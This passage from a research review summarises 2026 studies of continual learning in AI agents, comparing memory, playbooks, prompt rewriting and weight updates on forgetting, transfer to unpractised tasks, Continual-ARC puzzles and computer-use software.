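| Automatically retrieved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
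| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| A playbook revised after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Keeping the whole history worked about as well as any more elaborate method, though each series contained only tens of problems. The gains were clearest in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. With the best system, they were minimal in programming, poker and disease forecasting. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them.

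These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the systems updated its weights. The tests measure only how well an agent adapts to a particular job. An agent that learns one database's table names may gain nothing when it moves to another company.

### Eight ways of updating a small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares weight updates with other kinds of update on the same model, Qwen3-8B. It has eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models. Training takes place in K stages. After each stage i, the researchers test the model on every stage j and enter its accuracy, R, in a forgetting matrix. Row 0 holds the scores before any training. Backward and forward transfer are then

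$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}),\qquad \text{FWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k}-R_{0,k})$$

Suppose a model learns to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. Its accuracy on finance starts at 20 per cent, reaches 25 after the tool training and 60 after the finance training, then falls to 30 after the biology training. Finance contributes 5 points to the forward-transfer sum and −30 to the backward-transfer sum.

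The researchers used this sequence of subjects, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, raised finance performance by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all that gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE, which edits a written playbook, showed a similar pattern but was slightly more stable.

SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Two other methods, which compress information from the training material or make temporary weight changes for each input, forgot less than the prompt methods but did not steadily gain new skills.

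Another experiment tested whether a model could learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing facts that had stayed the same. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did better. It averaged 1.6 points above its starting score on changed facts and largely preserved the unchanged ones.

Much of this apparent damage came from the test. Many of the "changes" were only differences in formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers fixed both problems, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO still scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

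A third experiment used company reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. On later years, SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62 per cent, while the accuracy of GEPA, ACE and GRPO fell. Each year had only 50 test reports, so 62 per cent is 31 correct answers, compared with about 25 from guessing. This is weak evidence that SDFT had learned a lasting pattern.

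The researchers also tested chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, with each step depending on the one before. For example, an agent might create a label, rename it, then apply it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The eight-billion-parameter model failed every chain longer than one step until it trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40 per cent of three-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.

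The playbook and the weight training used different models, so this comparison can't show which kind of update is better. The smaller model also learned its skill by imitating another agent before the test, so the result is not evidence that it could have learned the same skill from its own work.

### Forgetting with fixed weights

An agent can forget even if its weights never change. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights and gave it tasks in blocks of 50. In one series, users' requests in one block lacked necessary details, so the agent had to ask for them. The requests in the next block were complete, and the agent lost credit for asking needless questions.

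With GEPA, success on incomplete requests rose by 15.5 points during the block of those requests, then fell by 13 during the next block. With ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves the most similar one, success rose by 12.5 points, then fell by 8. GEPA's rules were in a shared prompt, so they applied to every task. ReasoningBank could retrieve the wrong lesson because the two kinds of request looked alike.

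A harness can also preserve old skills well. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.4 per cent over a series of text tasks, with a final average score of 76 per cent. A version that put more emphasis on retention reduced forgetting to 0.27 per cent but learned new skills somewhat less well, so its final average was 71 per cent.

### Research agents that start faster

Stronger models may gain less from their own recent experience. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, while another started afresh each time.

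The researchers measured efficiency by averaging the best score found so far over the whole 30 minutes. An agent that finds an 80-point solution after three minutes averages 72, while one that finds it after fifteen averages 40, although both finish with 80. The table gives the effect of keeping experience, in points out of 100.

| Agent's model | Final score when starting afresh | Change in efficiency | Change in final score |
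|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

All five agents worked more efficiently when they kept their experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a substantially better solution. The average lead from keeping experience was 24 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the end. The lead came from an earlier or better first working solution. When Qin and colleagues removed both advantages from the comparison, no agent did better with its old experience.

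They also gave agents written lessons from either related or unrelated problems. The related lessons gave three of the four models better first solutions but made their overall search less efficient. In one case, very specific lessons led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker kind of forecasting model, so an agent has to judge when a lesson applies as well as remember it.

Most of these comparisons used one run of each kind, so small differences in final score mean little. The problems in each series were also closely related. The results are good evidence that experience saves time on similar work, but they don't test whether it makes an agent better at other kinds of work.

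### Testing tasks the agent has never practised

Five of the 2026 studies test agents beyond the tasks they have practised. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* and Chen and colleagues' study include tests on later tasks in the sequence, before the agent has learned from them. AGENTCL, Continual-ARC and a study of computer-use agents test agents on tasks or software outside their training. Continual Learning Bench and Continual AutoResearch measure progress only within a set of related problems.

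Keeping experience can make an agent worse at tasks it has not yet seen. After GEPA learned from simulated science experiments, the agent's success on ordinary requests to use software tools fell 5.5 points below its starting level. Shu and colleagues likewise found that memory often helped only a little on held-out tasks and sometimes harmed performance.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) designed a more direct comparison of memory and weight updates. Each task is a hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. An agent gets a stream of 200 puzzles, made from 25 rules with eight different grids each. New rules keep appearing, and old ones return after gaps. Since the grids always change, the agent can't repeat an old answer.

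The agent may submit answers or request worked examples. Each wrong answer or example costs one point, and failing a puzzle costs 16. After the stream, the researchers freeze everything the agent has learned, then test it on new grids for the familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with rules that never appeared. The saving is

$$S=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

where U is the agent's average cost and U₀ is the average cost for the same system with no experience. If experience cuts the cost from 10 points to 8, the saving is 20 per cent.

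| What the agent kept | Model | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | −2% |
| An automatically saved program for each rule | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% |
| Notes and programs, with expert instructions | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| Notes, without expert instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | −1% | −1% |
| Updated weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

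The small savings on new rules in the first four rows could be due to chance. Unlike updating the weights, saving programs did not make the agent measurably better at finding a new rule, though it helped a great deal when an old rule returned.

Some of the failures came from the harness. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six notes per session and chose them before the task was known, so the right note reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved little in three different harnesses until the researchers prompted it to store and reuse programs. It then saved 62 to 72 per cent on familiar rules, but nothing measurable on new ones.

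*CLIN* (2023) describes an agent with fixed weights that used written notes from earlier tasks in a simulated science laboratory. The notes raised its score on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points. They may have been more useful there than in Continual-ARC because the laboratory tasks shared facts about the same simulated world, while each Continual-ARC puzzle depends on its own rule.

### What the weight updates taught

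The weight training in Continual-ARC taught Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the responses of a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. As Qwen worked through the stream, GLM generated its own responses to the same situations. GLM had access to expert instructions that Qwen did not receive.

Part of what Qwen learned was how to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up. After training, it solved 47 to 52, well above both earlier scores, so it must also have learned something useful about solving the puzzles.

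The saving on new rules rose from 29 to 40 per cent when training covered 50 rules instead of 25, and stayed at about that level with 100 rules. This gives some support to the variety claim, although training on more rules also meant training on more puzzles.

The result is the clearest evidence in these studies that continued weight updates can make an agent more capable on tasks it has never practised. It doesn't show that general ability requires such updates, because the teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, solved 98 per cent of the puzzles in the stream when given expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried ways of training Qwen without a teacher's demonstrations, but these didn't work.

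The experiment also does not show that the training had to happen during the stream because, like the XLand and DiCode experiments, it did not include a copy trained on the same material in shuffled order.

### Computer-use agents that make their own practice tasks

An agent can also improve its weights by training on its own attempts. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) had agents explore unfamiliar programs, then used GPT-5 to write practice tasks based on what the agents found. After each round, the system wrote harder versions of tasks the agent usually solved and easier subtasks of those it usually failed. A model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and its judgements matched people's 93.7 per cent of the time.

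After three rounds of this training, an agent's success rate in the program it practised rose by 3 to 29 points. Xue and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on several programs in turn and tested it on six. The table gives success rates, including those for an email program that this model was never trained on.

| Programs in training, in order | Email program | Average over all six |
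|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 22.0% |
| Presentations | 64.5% | 28.5% |
| Presentations, algebra | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Presentations, algebra, spreadsheets | 68.9% | 29.8% |
| Presentations, algebra, spreadsheets, astronomy | 71.1% | 31.5% |
| Presentations, algebra, spreadsheets, astronomy, word processing | 66.7% | 31.7% |

This is real transfer, because the agent became better at email without practising it. But most of the gain came from the first program, and training on four more raised the email score by only another two points. Most of the further rise in the average came from programs the agent had since practised. The researchers suggest that the agent learned general habits, such as exploring a program and avoiding repeated actions. A stronger model may already have these habits on release.

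Another experiment compared ways of choosing the practice tasks for a different model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which initially succeeded on 31.1 per cent of presentation tasks.

| Practice tasks | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same set throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| New random tasks each round | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| New tasks adapted to the agent | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |

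The agent overfit when it trained repeatedly on one set of 256 tasks, but it kept improving when given new random tasks. This supports the claim that agents need varied tasks more than the claim that they need changing ones, since random generation doesn't necessarily change the overall mix of tasks. Adapted tasks produced the best results, but they were already 4.4 points ahead after the first round, when the system had no earlier results to adapt to. Their lead was 4.3 points at the end, so adaptation may not explain it.

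Xue and colleagues also tested what happens when familiar software changes. A new version, operating system or screen resolution reduced an agent's success rate by up to 51 per cent of its previous level, and further training in the new conditions recovered much of the loss. This supports the view that an agent may need to keep learning to stay competent. However, the two original models solved only 6.5 and 15.3 per cent of spreadsheet tasks even in the usual version. A stronger agent might cope with such changes by exploring the new menus and keeping notes, without changes to its weights.
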